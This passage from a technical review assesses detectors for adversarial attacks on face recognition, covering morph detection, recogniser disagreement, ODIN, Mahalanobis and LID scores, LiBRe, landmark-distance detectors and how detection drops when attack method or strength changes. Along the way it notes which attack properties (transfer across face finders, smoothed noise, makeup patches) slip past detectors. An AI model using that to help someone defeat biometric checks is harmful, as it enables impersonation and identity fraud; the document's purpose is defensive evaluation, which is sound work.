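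At the threshold where the missed-attack and false-alarm rates were equal, both were below 1% for swapped faces and zero for silicone masks, though the mask tests used few images. They were about 4% for makeup that imitated another person, 2% to 6% for morphs (photographs blended from two people), and 18% to 24% for light retouching. The error for swaps was low partly because one of the two swap tests was easy. In that test, the trusted photograph showed the person whose face the software had replaced, so an ordinary matcher would probably have rejected the pair anyway.

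The experiments did not include adversarial noise, which is a particular problem for this method. A successful impersonation moves the probe's embedding close to the victim's, so the difference between the two can look like that of a genuine pair. The detector therefore needs a different recognition network from the matcher's, and it can help only if the attack does not transfer to that network. After a successful evasion, the matcher has already rejected the pair, and comparing the embeddings does not show whether the person altered the photograph or used somebody else's passport.

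The best evidence for differential detection comes from morphed passport photographs, which can let two people travel on one document. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested morph detectors since 2019, partly on morphs that developers have never seen. Ngan and Grother (2025) report in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that single-image detectors can work well on morphs made with tools covered in their training data but often do very poorly on others. Differential detectors, which also use a trusted live photograph, perform more consistently across tools. In May 2026, one of the leading differential detectors caught roughly 72% of morphs while flagging one genuine photograph in 100, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Ngan suggested running such detectors in the background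 first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

The same design can apply to adversarial faces, because it relies more on who is in the picture than on the traces of a particular tool. The 72% figure does not carry over, however. A morph contains features of both people, so it resembles each of them to any recognition network. In an impersonation made with faint noise, the visible face is entirely the attacker's. A second network that the noise does not affect should detect this more easily than a morph, because it is comparing two different people. If the noise does affect the second network, the comparison may miss the attack.

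### Agreement between recognisers and between frames

A system can also give the same pair of photographs to several recognition networks. Suppose an attacker raises the similarity score of two strangers from 0.02 to 0.40 on the network that the system uses, while a second network scores the pair at 0.05. The first network accepts the pair and the second rejects it, which is a reason to suspect an attack. The networks will sometimes disagree on unaltered pairs near the threshold too, so the operator first has to measure how often that happens.

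For classifiers, such a check can be a vote. *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (2020) has several models label the same image and counts the result as an error if no label gets more than half the votes. Face matchers have no labels to vote on, and their embeddings can't be compared directly because each network arranges its 512 numbers in its own way. The check can only compare the networks' similarity scores or decisions.

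Several networks also add little if one image fools them all. Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness for Face Recognition*, trained three face networks with a method that makes a group of classifiers more diverse. The networks became no harder to fool, and accuracy on AgeDB-30, a test with large age differences, fell from 94.2% to 90.5%. Each network learns its own centres for the people in its training data, so two networks can place a face in different directions while keeping it at the same angle to their own centres. This makes the networks look diverse but changes little. Amada and colleagues then made all three networks share one set of centres and pushed their embeddings apart. The group became harder to fool than a single network, and its accuracy on AgeDB-30 rose to 95.2%. The experiment measured resistance to attack and did not test how reliably disagreement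 between the networks would reveal one.

Kim, Kim and Woo tested disagreement as an alarm, though with eight deepfake detectors instead of face recognisers. They cropped each image in three ways and recorded how much each detector's output changed, which gave 24 numbers per image. The best single number had an AUC of 0.76, and all 24 together reached 0.98. However, resaving ordinary photographs as JPEG files produced almost the same pattern of changes. On the test images of a public competition, the false-alarm rate rose from 6.7% at the highest estimated JPEG quality to 87.2% at the lowest. A bank that accepts photographs from old phones could wrongly flag most of the customers who use them.

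A single recogniser might provide a similar check if it processes each photograph with two face finders. *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues, 2019) applies a comparable idea to classifiers, checking a model's behaviour on an image against its behaviour on a geometrically transformed copy. In the experiments by Croft and colleagues, LowKey images made with MTCNN had an average similarity of −0.25 to other photographs of the same person in the MTCNN system, but 0.33 in the Dlib system. A gap that large would be odd for an ordinary photograph. But when Croft and colleagues computed the attack over several face finders, the two averages moved to −0.11 and 0.16, so an attacker can narrow the gap. The JPEG results are another reason to test the idea on poor photographs before relying on it.

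Cameras at gates and on phones can supply several frames. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) estimates how things move between frames, uses this to approximate the current frame from earlier ones, and checks whether a model gives consistent outputs for the approximate and real frames. It detected more than 95% of adversarial frames in tasks such as locating objects and estimating body pose, but the paper did not test face recognition. Comparing frames could help especially against physical attacks. Ibsen, Ide and colleagues cite an experiment in which printed glasses made a recogniser report the chosen victim in an average of about 68% of video frames. A system that checked every frame would have had reason to doubt the match, because the recogniser did not report the victim in about a third of them. Comparing frames is less useful against someone who feeds in a prepared video, because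 they can make its frames more consistent, and it is rarely possible for passport applications, which usually come with only one photograph.

### When the enrolled image is the altered one

Attackers can also alter the enrolled image, which a detector that checks only probes would never examine. In the preprocessing experiments, the altered photographs were in the gallery and the probes were clean, as would happen if a company built a gallery from pictures that people had protected before posting them. A morphed passport photograph is also an enrolled image.

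Ibsen, Gonzalez-Soler and colleagues note that either image can be the trusted one, depending on the situation. At a staffed border, the agency captures the traveller's face live with its own camera, so the passport photograph is the one in doubt. When a customer logs in to a bank from home, the bank may have better reason to trust the photograph it took at a branch. If an applicant uploaded the first photograph and later sends the probe from their own phone, the operator has no trusted image, and a match shows only that the two images agree.

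An altered image affects every later comparison once it is enrolled, so the best time to check it is before it enters the database. Ngan and Grother recommend taking the photograph in front of trained staff where possible, or in a booth that sends it directly to the agency and protects it against tampering. For a renewal, the agency can compare the new photograph with all the applicant's earlier ones. It can also search the whole database, since a search with a morph may return two different people, or the right person with an unusually low score.

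Some systems keep the embedding and delete the photograph. Their operators cannot later run a pixel-based detector on the image or use a second recognition network to compute another embedding from it.

### After an alarm

Rejecting a suspicious image is a suitable response to impersonation, because it stops a stranger from opening someone else's account, and an honest customer who is wrongly flagged can try again. Against evasion, rejection can help the attacker avoid being recognized. When a camera is searching a crowd for wanted people, discarding a suspicious image achieves nothing, so the system has to alert somebody or keep the image.

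Taking a new photograph works against both attacks if the operator controls the camera and the person is still there, because it replaces a digitally altered file and lets staff ask the person to remove glasses or a sticker. Ngan and Grother describe such steps for morphs. When a detector flags a photograph submitted with a passport application, they suggest rejecting the application, keeping the documents as evidence and asking for a new photograph from a trusted source. At a border, an officer can take a second live photograph and compare it with the first one and the passport. If the two live photographs match each other well but score low against a recently issued passport, the passport photograph is probably the problem. The officer can also check fingerprints or irises if the passport stores them, since agencies usually collect these in person.

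Human reviewers should be best at catching impersonation by faint noise, because the two faces the network matched still look different to them. Morphs are harder to catch because they resemble both people. Evasion is harder still when there is no name to start from, because a reviewer can see that a photograph looks odd but can't compare it by eye with 1.6 million mugshots. Reviewers may also need more information than the image and an alarm. *Doctor Trigger* (2026) is a proposed system for publishers that checks circulating face images against a stored record. It passes routine cases automatically and sends discrepancies to a person, who sees the scores and can request missing information before deciding.

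Cleaning the image is riskier for impersonation than for evasion. If cleaning works on an evasion, the face matches its enrolled photograph again, as in the FaceGuard tests. If it fails, the person remains unmatched, as before. Cleaning an impersonation should lower the score so that the matcher rejects the pair, but if it fails, the system may admit an intruder whom the detector had already flagged. A system that controls access to an account or a building should therefore act on the detector's alarm even when the cleaned image matches.

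The operator often can't tell whether cleaning has worked. As *Defending Black Box Facial Recognition Classifiers Against Adversarial Attacks* points out, a live verification system doesn't have the true identity behind an incoming image to check its answer against. Cleaning mostly failed against the method in *AEGIS* (2025), which alters three-dimensional face avatars so that they no longer match their owners. In tests with 60 people, simple filters and two image-restoration networks recovered none of the matches. A chain of noise removal, restoration and compression recovered 15%, or nine people, when the alteration was fainter.

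### What existing tests cover

Companies that sell identity checks often cite two kinds of independent tests. Presentation-attack tests cover what someone shows to the camera and follow the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3. Injection tests cover images or video that someone feeds into the system without going through the camera, and the European specification for them is CEN/TS 18099.

The definition in ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers anything presented to the camera to interfere with the system, including adversarial glasses, but in practice testers choose which objects to try. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation* describes a 2026 certification that covered attacks such as printed photographs, screen replays and masks. Such a certificate is therefore little evidence that a system can detect patterned glasses unless the laboratory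 tested them.

A 2026 injection test shows the same limit. Biometric Update's *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* reports that the laboratory BixeLab made 900 attack attempts of ten types on software from Idemia Public Security. None succeeded, and the software wrongly rejected two of 300 genuine users. The article names five of the ten types: deepfakes, face swaps, replays, morphs and avatar reenactments, in which an attacker's movements drive an artificial face. It does not name adversarial perturbations, so the result is not evidence that the software can detect them.

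The sample size also limits what the result shows about the attacks BixeLab did try. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 900 would put the overall success rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If BixeLab divided the attempts equally among the ten types, each type had 90, and the upper bound for any one type would be about 3%.

Injection defences may still stop some adversarial faces without identifying them as adversarial. Innovatrics, another supplier, says its injection detector checks whether the video came from the device's physical camera. Such a check could block an altered image inserted after the camera, however faint the noise. It doesn't help when the system is meant to accept files, as with an online passport application or a gallery built from social media. It also doesn't help against printed glasses, because the camera records them normally.

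## Reusing detectors built for classifiers

A recognition network computes many thousands of intermediate numbers as it turns a photograph into an embedding. A detector can use them with little extra computation, because the network computes them anyway. Wang, Li and colleagues timed two such detectors at 1.8 and 2.6 seconds per 100 images in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (2025). A detector that needed a separate image-generating network took nearly 400 seconds.

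Most of these detectors come from research on classifiers. They measure how strongly an image belongs to one of the classes, how far it lies from a class average, or how its nearest neighbours are arranged. A face matcher doesn't always have the information needed for these measurements, especially when it has only one photograph of a person who was not in the network's training data.

### Class scores

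The last layer of a classifier gives every class a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 1. The detector ODIN uses the largest share to measure how normal an image is. Liang, Li and Srikant designed it in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) to detect images of a kind that the training data didn't contain, such as a street photograph given to an animal classifier. Other researchers later tried it on adversarial faces.

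With N classes and raw scores f₁ to f_N, the share of class i is

S_i = exp(f_i / T) / (exp(f₁ / T) + … + exp(f_N / T))

T is called the temperature. Networks normally use T = 1, at which the largest share quickly gets so close to 1 that it is barely informative. Suppose the raw scores for cat, dog and horse are 12, 2 and 1 for one picture and 22, 2 and 1 for another. At T = 1, the cat's share is above 0.9999 for both. At T = 1,000, a value that Liang and colleagues used, all the shares are near one third, but the cat's share is 0.3357 for the first picture and 0.3379 for the second. The difference is small, but it reflects how far the cat's score is ahead of the others, and a detector can set a threshold between the two values.

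ODIN also alters each image slightly before scoring it. It computes the gradient, as an attacker would, but uses it to raise the largest share. This share tends to rise more for ordinary images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their scores. The operator sets the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images pass. On a network with ten classes, ODIN reduced the proportion of unfamiliar images that passed from 34.7% to 4.3%. With 100 classes, 17.3% of the same unfamiliar images passed, although that network was also less accurate at classifying ordinary images.

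A face matcher has no class scores, because engineers discard the last layer after training. An operator could keep that layer, but its classes are the people in the training set. Almost no traveller at a passport gate is in that set, so a low top score would be normal there and only weak evidence of an attack.

Another option is to treat the enrolled people as the classes and their similarity scores as the raw scores. In verification there is only one enrolled person, so N = 1 and the formula divides a number by itself, giving a share of 1 for every probe, attacked or not. A gallery of many people avoids this problem. But a successful impersonation then gives the victim a large share, while an honest visitor who isn't enrolled may produce no large share, so ODIN would tend to pass the impersonator and flag the visitor.

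### Distance to class averages

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the features of an image, meaning the numbers that a layer of the network outputs for it. They average the features of each class over the training images and then score a new image x by its distance from the nearest average:

M(x) = max over classes c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

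Here f(x) is the list of features, μ_c is the average for class c, and the raised ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so the multiplication works. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. Lee and colleagues use one Σ for all classes. Without the minus sign, the expression is the squared Mahalanobis distance.

This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where images of one class vary little. Suppose an image has two features that vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25 within a class. An image that is 2 units from the average in the first feature alone has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1, while one that is 2 units away in the second alone has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16. An attack that pushes the features in an unusual direction can therefore get a suspicious score without moving them far.

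Lee and colleagues compute M at several layers, change the image slightly as ODIN does, and combine the layers' scores using weights learned from clean and attacked examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the combined score detected the Carlini–Wagner attack with an AUC of 0.96.

In a face matcher, the class averages would belong to the people in the training set. A traveller's distance from the nearest of them mostly reflects whether the traveller happens to look like somebody in the training data. Lee and colleagues do have a way to add a class later without retraining the network, which sounds like what enrolment needs. It averages the features of the new class's images and then updates the covariance:

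new Σ = C/(C + 1) × old Σ + 1/(C + 1) × covariance of the new class

where C is the number of classes before the addition. With a single photograph, the average is the photograph itself and the new covariance is zero. Every enrolment therefore shrinks Σ a little. If a network with 85,000 training people enrolled a million travellers this way, Σ would end up at 85,000/1,085,000, or about 8%, of its original size. All squared distances would be nearly 13 times as large, although nobody's face had become more unusual.

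The operator could leave Σ unchanged and use the enrolled photograph as the average. M then becomes a weighted distance between the probe and the enrolled image, which makes it a second match score. A successful impersonation would probably also score well on this measure at the final embedding. Earlier layers might reveal more, but lighting and head angle also make two honest photographs of one person differ a good deal there. Lee and colleagues tested how well their method recognised images of added classes, which doesn't show how well it would detect attacks on those classes.

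### How the neighbours are arranged

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data has around one image, without using class labels. On a flat sheet of evenly scattered points, doubling the radius of a circle takes in four times as many points, so the sheet's dimension is ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a ball takes in eight times as many, so the dimension is ln 8 / ln 2 = 3.

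Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate this number from the distances r₁ to r_k between an image and its k nearest neighbours, ordered from nearest to farthest:

LID(x) = −1 / [(1/k) × (ln(r₁/r_k) + ln(r₂/r_k) + … + ln(r_k/r_k))]

Four neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the estimate is 12.5. A high value means the neighbours are all about equally far away.

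Ma and colleagues expect adversarial images to have high local intrinsic dimensionality because natural images occupy only a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values. An attack that can change every pixel is likely to move the image slightly off that surface. The image's nearest neighbours then come from several parts of the surface, and together they span more dimensions than any one part.

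To use this in a detector, Ma and colleagues compute the features of the new image and a batch of 100 clean training images at every layer of the network. At each layer, they estimate the new image's LID from its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in the batch. A simple statistical model, trained on clean, noisy and attacked images, then uses these estimates to classify the image as adversarial or not. On CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUC of 0.99 against an attack by Carlini and Wagner and 0.82 against the one-step gradient attack.

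LID doesn't require the identity of the person in a photograph, so it avoids the problem of missing classes. But in the CIFAR-10 network, its estimates for attacked and clean images began to separate only in the layers near the output, and they differed most after the softmax. A face matcher doesn't use a softmax, so it lacks the layer where the signal was strongest.

A batch of 100 images from ten classes contains about ten from each class, so a picture of a cat has other cats nearby. If the batch instead comes from 85,000 people with equally many photographs each, there is a 94% chance that it contains no two photographs of the same person. The neighbours of a traveller's face will then nearly all be strangers, at almost the same distance. If embeddings were spread evenly over a sphere in 512 dimensions, the local dimension estimated from the 20 nearest of 100 strangers would be about 77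 for both clean and attacked photographs.

This calculation covers only the final embedding and assumes an idealised spread. Real embeddings crowd together in places, and earlier layers could still contain a signal. Even so, the calculation gives a reason to doubt that LID's results on ten classes will carry over to faces.

LID can also fail on ordinary image classifiers. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found it ineffective on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 when the attacker had made the images with a different network from the one under attack. Attackers of face systems often have to make their images this way.

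### Disagreement between copies of a layer

Some detectors measure the network's uncertainty instead. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *LiBRe*, designed one that does not need class scores, and gave open-set face recognition as an example of a task where such scores are of little use. They replace the last few layers before the output with several copies that have slightly different weights. Each copy produces its own list of features for the same image, and the detector measures how much the n lists z₁ to zₙ differ:

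U(x) = (|z₁|² + … + |zₙ|² − n × |average z|²) / (n − 1)

If two copies output (3, 4) and (4, 3), each list has a squared length of 25, and their average, (3.5, 3.5), has a squared length of 24.5. U is then 25 + 25 − 2 × 24.5 = 1. If both copies output the same list, U is 0. The calculation works for any face, even one that nobody has enrolled.

Disagreement alone is not a reliable sign of an attack. Ma and colleagues tested an older uncertainty-based detector trained on one-step attacks on CIFAR-10. Its AUC against a 50-step attack was 0.03, meaning it almost always scored attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. The attack had probably pushed the images so far into the wrong class that the network was more certain about them than about clean images. A deep-feature impersonation could have a similar effect, because it aims for the middle of the region of feature space where the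 victim's photographs lie.

LiBRe is designed to correct for this during training. It adds uniformly random noise to ordinary images and trains the copies to disagree on these noisy images, without using any attack images. Deng and colleagues argue that random noise within a limit covers every attack within the same limit. Any such attack could come up by chance, but in a face crop with 37,632 pixel values, random noise will practically never match the pattern of an attacker's noise. The copies may therefore not disagree on real attacks, and tests are needed to find out whether they do.

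### Known faces as landmarks

Massoli and colleagues built a detector that uses the distances between the face in the probe image and the faces of known people. The person in the probe doesn't have to be one of them, because even a stranger's face lies at some distance from each known face, and an attack on the image may change the pattern of those distances.

The recognition network has 16 blocks of layers. After each block, the detector averages the output over the whole image to get one list of features. It then measures the distance from this list to a representative list for each of 500 known people, taken from the same block. The representative list is either the average over the person's photographs or the list for the medoid, the photograph closest to the middle of the group. This gives 16 × 500 = 8,000 distances for each image.

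A small network then uses the 8,000 distances to classify the image as clean or attacked. Massoli and colleagues tried both a simple multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer of 100 units and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is designed for sequences. The LSTM suits this task because the distances form a sequence that follows the image through the 16 blocks.

Massoli and colleagues trained these detectors on three attacks against a classifier, then tested them on deep-feature attacks, which were not used in training. The table's AUCs for the classifier attacks come from the version with the best average, and those for the deep-feature attacks come from the best version in each column.

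| Attack | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method (repeated gradient steps) | 0.986 | 0.929 |
| The same with momentum | 0.991 | 0.930 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.904 | 0.599 |
| Average of the three classifier attacks | 0.960 | 0.819 |
| Deep-feature, pixel limit 5 out of 255 | 0.976 | 0.671 |
| Deep-feature, pixel limit 10 out of 255 | 0.980 | 0.700 |

Switching from classifier attacks to deep-feature attacks did not lower the detection AUC when the attack targeted a chosen person, but the AUC fell from 0.819 to at most 0.700 when the attack could succeed by matching any wrong person.

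Massoli and colleagues attribute the weak results on untargeted attacks to the same early stop that limited evasion. The image only has to move a short distance to reach the nearest wrong person, which leaves little change for a distance-based detector to measure. The explanation also fits the classifier attacks, where untargeted versions were harder to detect for all three methods.

Attack strength also differs between the rows. The two iterative attacks could change a pixel value by about 8 to 77 out of 255, depending on the setting, and the deep-feature attack by at most 5 to 10. Larger changes are generally easier to detect, so they may have raised the classifier average. The Carlini–Wagner attack on the classifier is a better comparison because it also searches for a small change. Its untargeted version was slightly harder to detect (AUC 0.60) than the deep-feature attack on the matcher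 (0.67 to 0.70).

The best version of the detector also varies with the attack. The MLP with straight-line distances scored 0.980 on targeted deep-feature attacks but only 0.467 on untargeted ones, which is worse than guessing. The LSTM with cosine distances, which did best on classifier attacks, scored between 0.53 and 0.57 on untargeted deep-feature attacks. The LSTM with straight-line distances did reasonably well on both kinds of deep-feature attack, scoring about 0.97 on targeted and 0.70 on untargeted ones, but an operator with only the classifier results would have had no reason to choose it.

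The experiment leaves out two situations that matter in practice. The same 500 people supplied the landmarks, the training images and the test images, so the detector was never tested on new people. Also, few of the untargeted images would have evaded verification. To get below the match threshold, an evader has to move the embedding further, and that larger change might be easier to detect. The 0.70 therefore doesn't measure how well the detector would do against a successful evasion.

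### Whether identity training removes the evidence

Even a detector that needs no classes depends on what information the network keeps from the image. A recognition network learns to give all photographs of a person nearly the same embedding, whatever the lighting, camera or compression. Training rewards it for discarding anything that doesn't help identify the person, which seems to include faint traces of tampering. Deb and colleagues conclude that the features inside a recognition network mainly represent identity and contain little that separates attacked faces from clean ones.

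The network can't discard the attacker's noise completely, because then the attack would have no effect. The noise changes the embedding, but the change resembles a change of person, which is normal in an open-set system. Classifiers also learn to ignore whatever doesn't affect the class, so face recognition networks may differ from them here only in degree.

Deb and colleagues based their conclusion on a comparison of earlier detectors, published with FaceGuard in 2020. They trained the detectors on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of photographs of about 10,500 people, after removing everyone who also appeared in the LFW test set. The test covered six kinds of attack, all of which were included in the detectors' training. For each attack, it used 9,164 clean photographs and the same number of attacked ones, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

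| Detector | What it uses | Average accuracy | Accuracy on its hardest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain image-based network (2017) | Pixels | 97.5% | 92.7% |
| Goswami's detector (2019) | Distances to average features at several layers | 79.4% | 53.0% |
| ODIN | Class scores | 77.0% | 50.0% |
| Massoli's detector, LSTM | Distances to known people | 70.1% | 53.8% |
| Massoli's detector, MLP | Distances to known people | 69.2% | 52.0% |
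| UAP-D (2018) | Hand-designed image statistics | 64.3% | 51.1% |
| SmartBox (2018) | Hand-designed image statistics | 56.8% | 51.0% |

The plain image-based network is a small network that learns to tell clean pictures from attacked ones without using the recognition network. It did far better than the detectors that rely on class scores or internal features. The detectors ranked in the same order on two other face datasets, CelebA and FFHQ. The image-based network averaged 94.4% on CelebA and 96.9% on FFHQ, compared with 69.0% and 74.6% for ODIN and 63.7% and 69.6% for Massoli's LSTM.

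UAP-D and SmartBox also work on the image and ignore the recognition network, but they did worse than the detectors that use its features. Learning directly from the pixels seems to have mattered more than avoiding the network.

A detector's average accuracy across attacks can hide its failure on one of them. Massoli's LSTM had an accuracy of 88.3% on DeepFool, a gradient-based attack, and 53.8% on GFLM, which warps the face. Both tests used the same clean photographs. To reach 88.3% on DeepFool, the detector must have labelled at least 76.6% of the clean photographs correctly, even if it caught every attack. Its accuracy of 53.8% on GFLM therefore means that it caught at most 31% of the warped faces, although it had been trained on warped faces.

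Deb and colleagues used a fixed alarm threshold of 0.5 for every detector. A detector can rank attacked images above clean ones and still get a low accuracy if most of its scores fall on one side of 0.5. The 70% accuracy for Massoli's LSTM therefore doesn't directly contradict the AUC of 0.96 in the original experiment. The attacks also differed, and unlike in the original experiment, the people in the test images weren't in the detector's training data.

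Another result in the same study counts against the identity explanation. When Deb and colleagues trained Massoli's LSTM on three attacks instead of six, leaving out the gradient-based ones, its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 92.6% on warped faces and from 55.2% to 96.8% on SemanticAdv, which changes facial features. The MLP improved by similar amounts, to 86.5% and 94.8%.

The recognition network's intermediate layers had evidently kept enough information to detect both attacks, but the detector failed to use it with all six. Perhaps warped faces and faint noise change the distances in different ways, and a network with only 100 hidden units couldn't learn all the patterns at once. Training might also have favoured the attacks that were easier to learn. The final embedding may well contain less information, but Massoli's detector doesn't rely on that embedding alone.

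### LID and LiBRe on objects and faces

The 2025 comparison tested LID and LiBRe on object images from ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, and on face images from LFW. The table gives the AUCs.

| Images | Attack | LID | LiBRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | Range over eight attacks with faint noise | 0.89–0.98 | 0.86–0.95 |
| Faces | TIPIM (faint noise) | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Faces | Glasses | 0.65 | 0.81 |
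| Faces | Sticker | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Faces | Mask | 0.53 | 0.999 |

LID did much worse on faces than on objects, and on stickers and masks it was close to guessing. LiBRe was nearly perfect on masks but poor on the privacy tool TIPIM. The attacks and the photographs changed along with the task, so face matching may not be the cause of LID's poor results. Stickers, glasses and masks cover part of the face with a strong pattern, while LID's theory concerns small changes that move an image slightly off the surface of natural images.

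TIPIM gives the fairest comparison because it adds faint noise within the same pixel limit as the ImageNet100 attacks, 4 out of 255. Both detectors scored much lower against TIPIM than against any of the eight attacks on ImageNet100. This is some evidence that they lose accuracy on faces, but it comes from one attack, which the researchers did not run on ImageNet100.

Three detectors in the same comparison that don't depend on the protected network had AUCs above 0.92 on each of the four face attacks, so the images themselves contained evidence of the attacks. ODIN reached only 0.63 on Adv-Makeup and 0.70 on AMT-GAN, the two cosmetic attacks on which Wang and colleagues tested it.

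LiBRe's result on masks also needs careful interpretation, because the clean images were ordinary LFW photographs, in which people rarely cover their faces. A detector could score almost perfectly on this test by flagging anything unusual over the mouth and nose, but it would also flag an honest visitor in a patterned mask. Including harmless masks, glasses and stickers among the clean images would show whether LiBRe detects the attack or only the object.

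To measure how much harder face matching itself makes detection, researchers would have to keep the network, photographs and attack images the same and change only the decision rule. Rozsa and colleagues did something close to this for attack success, but none of these detector comparisons does. Massoli and colleagues come closest, using the same recognition network, people and detectors, but their attacks on the matcher had a different aim and made smaller changes to the images than most of their attacks on the classifier.

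An experiment could also test whether these detectors fail because strangers have no class in the recognition network or because the network's features keep only information about identity. Researchers could keep the network's last layer and run ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on new photographs of people from the training set and on photographs of strangers, using the same attack at the same strength. If detection worked for the people from the training set but failed for the strangers, the missing classes would be the likely cause. If it failed for both groups while an image-based detector succeeded, it would be more likely that the network's features don't retain evidence of the attack.

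## Measuring how far detection falls when the attack changes

Most of the accuracy figures so far are for attacks that the detectors were trained on. An attacker can use a different method, so an operator also needs to know the generalisation gap, which is how much accuracy the detector loses when the attack changes.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

Researchers measure how far detection falls by training a detector on clean faces and one attack or group of attacks, then testing it on attacks it has never seen. The photographs, the limit on pixel changes and the alarm threshold should stay the same, so that only the attack method changes. Researchers have to set the threshold using clean images and known attacks, because an operator can't tune it on an attack that doesn't exist yet. If a detector catches 95% of images made with a known attack and 40% of those made with a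 new one at that threshold, detection has fallen by 55 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues ran this test in their 2023 study of self-perturbed faces. They trained Xception, an image-classification network, five times. Each time, they used real faces from CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution celebrity portraits, and faces altered by a single attack. They tested each detector on 1,000 altered faces per attack, with each pixel value changed by at most 5 out of 255.

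The five attacks change the image in different ways:

- FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, moves nearly every pixel value up or down by the full limit.
- PGD repeats smaller steps, so the size of the change varies more from pixel to pixel.
- DIM also repeats small steps, but randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, which helps the attack transfer to other models.
- TIM blurs the gradient before each step, so neighbouring pixels tend to change together.
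- Adv-Makeup uses a generative network to paint something like eye shadow around the eyes and leaves the rest of the face alone.

The table gives the percentage of altered faces that each detector caught.

| Tested on | Trained on FGSM | Trained on PGD | Trained on DIM | Trained on TIM | Trained on Adv-Makeup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100 | 99.4 | 98.7 | 71.3 | 22.1 |
| PGD | 99.9 | 100 | 99.4 | 85.8 | 19.9 |
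| DIM | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 79.5 | 19.5 |
| TIM | 49.2 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 93.2 | 23.2 |
| Adv-Makeup | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.5 |

The detectors trained on FGSM, PGD and DIM caught almost all of one another's attacks. But the PGD detector caught only 6.8% of the TIM attacks and none of the makeup attacks. Its average over the five attacks, 61%, would obscure both failures, so detection rates should be reported separately for each attack.

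The table covers only altered faces, so it has no false-alarm rates. The four detectors trained on gradient attacks probably had low false-alarm rates, since they flagged none of the 1,000 makeup faces, and most of each makeup image is unaltered. The makeup detector's false-alarm rate is harder to judge. It flagged about a fifth of the faces from every gradient attack, but it would have done the same if it wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean faces.

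A result of zero might also mean only that the threshold was too high. Wang and colleagues report AUCs, which don't depend on the threshold, for a more elaborate detector that they also trained only on FGSM. It scored 0.72 on TIM, 0.52 on Adv-Makeup and 0.51 on AMT-GAN, the other makeup attack. Lowering the threshold would have caught more TIM faces but raised more false alarms, and on the makeup attacks it would have been little better than flagging faces at random.

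### What the detector learns

A detector learns whatever best separates its training attacks from clean faces, and for faint noise this is often the fine texture. Suppose an attack moves every pixel value by 5, up or down, and the detector measures how much the changes differ between neighbouring pixels. If ρ is the correlation between neighbouring changes, the average squared difference is

5² + 5² − 2 × 5² × ρ = 50 × (1 − ρ)

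When neighbouring pixels change independently, ρ is 0 and the detector's signal is 50. If smoothing raises ρ to 0.9, the signal falls by nine tenths, to 5, even though the pixels change by the same amount.

An experiment with artificial noise supports this explanation. When Wang and colleagues trained a detector on faces with independent random noise, its AUC was 0.996 on FGSM and 0.645 on TIM. With noise that was uniform within small blocks, the AUC was 0.814 on FGSM and 0.989 on TIM.

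The same idea may explain why the TIM detector did fairly well on the other gradient attacks. To catch smoothed noise, it had to respond to small differences between neighbouring pixels, and the unsmoothed attacks produce larger differences.

Attacks also differ in where and how they change the face. If a detector averages evidence over the whole picture, a painted patch covering 5% of it has little effect on the result. A warp may add no noise for a detector to find.

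The overall similarity of two attacks' noise poorly predicts how well a detector trained on one will detect the other. Wang and colleagues sorted the noise from seven gradient attacks into seven clusters. FGSM had a cluster to itself and PGD very nearly did, yet a detector trained on either one detected more than 99% of the other's adversarial images.

The size of the gap also depends on the detector. SID, a 2021 method, combines the recognition network's features with a wavelet transform, which separates coarse detail from fine. When SID was trained on FGSM, its AUC on CelebA-HQ was 0.97 for FGSM, 0.81 for TIM and 0.63 for PGD. PGD was the hardest of the eight gradient attacks for SID to detect, but the Xception detector, also trained on FGSM, caught 99.9% of PGD images.

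### Changing the strength

A detector can fail even when the attack method stays the same and only the limit on how far each pixel can change is different. Wang and colleagues trained detectors on FGSM attacks at six limits and tested each detector at all six. The table shows the percentage of attacks caught, with limits out of 255.

| Trained at | Tested at 1 | Tested at 2 | Tested at 3 | Tested at 5 | Tested at 10 | Tested at 15 |
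|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9 | 52.5 | 62.0 | 54.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 3 | 26.6 | 86.8 | 95.2 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 9.2 | 54.3 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 66.2 | 100 | 100 |
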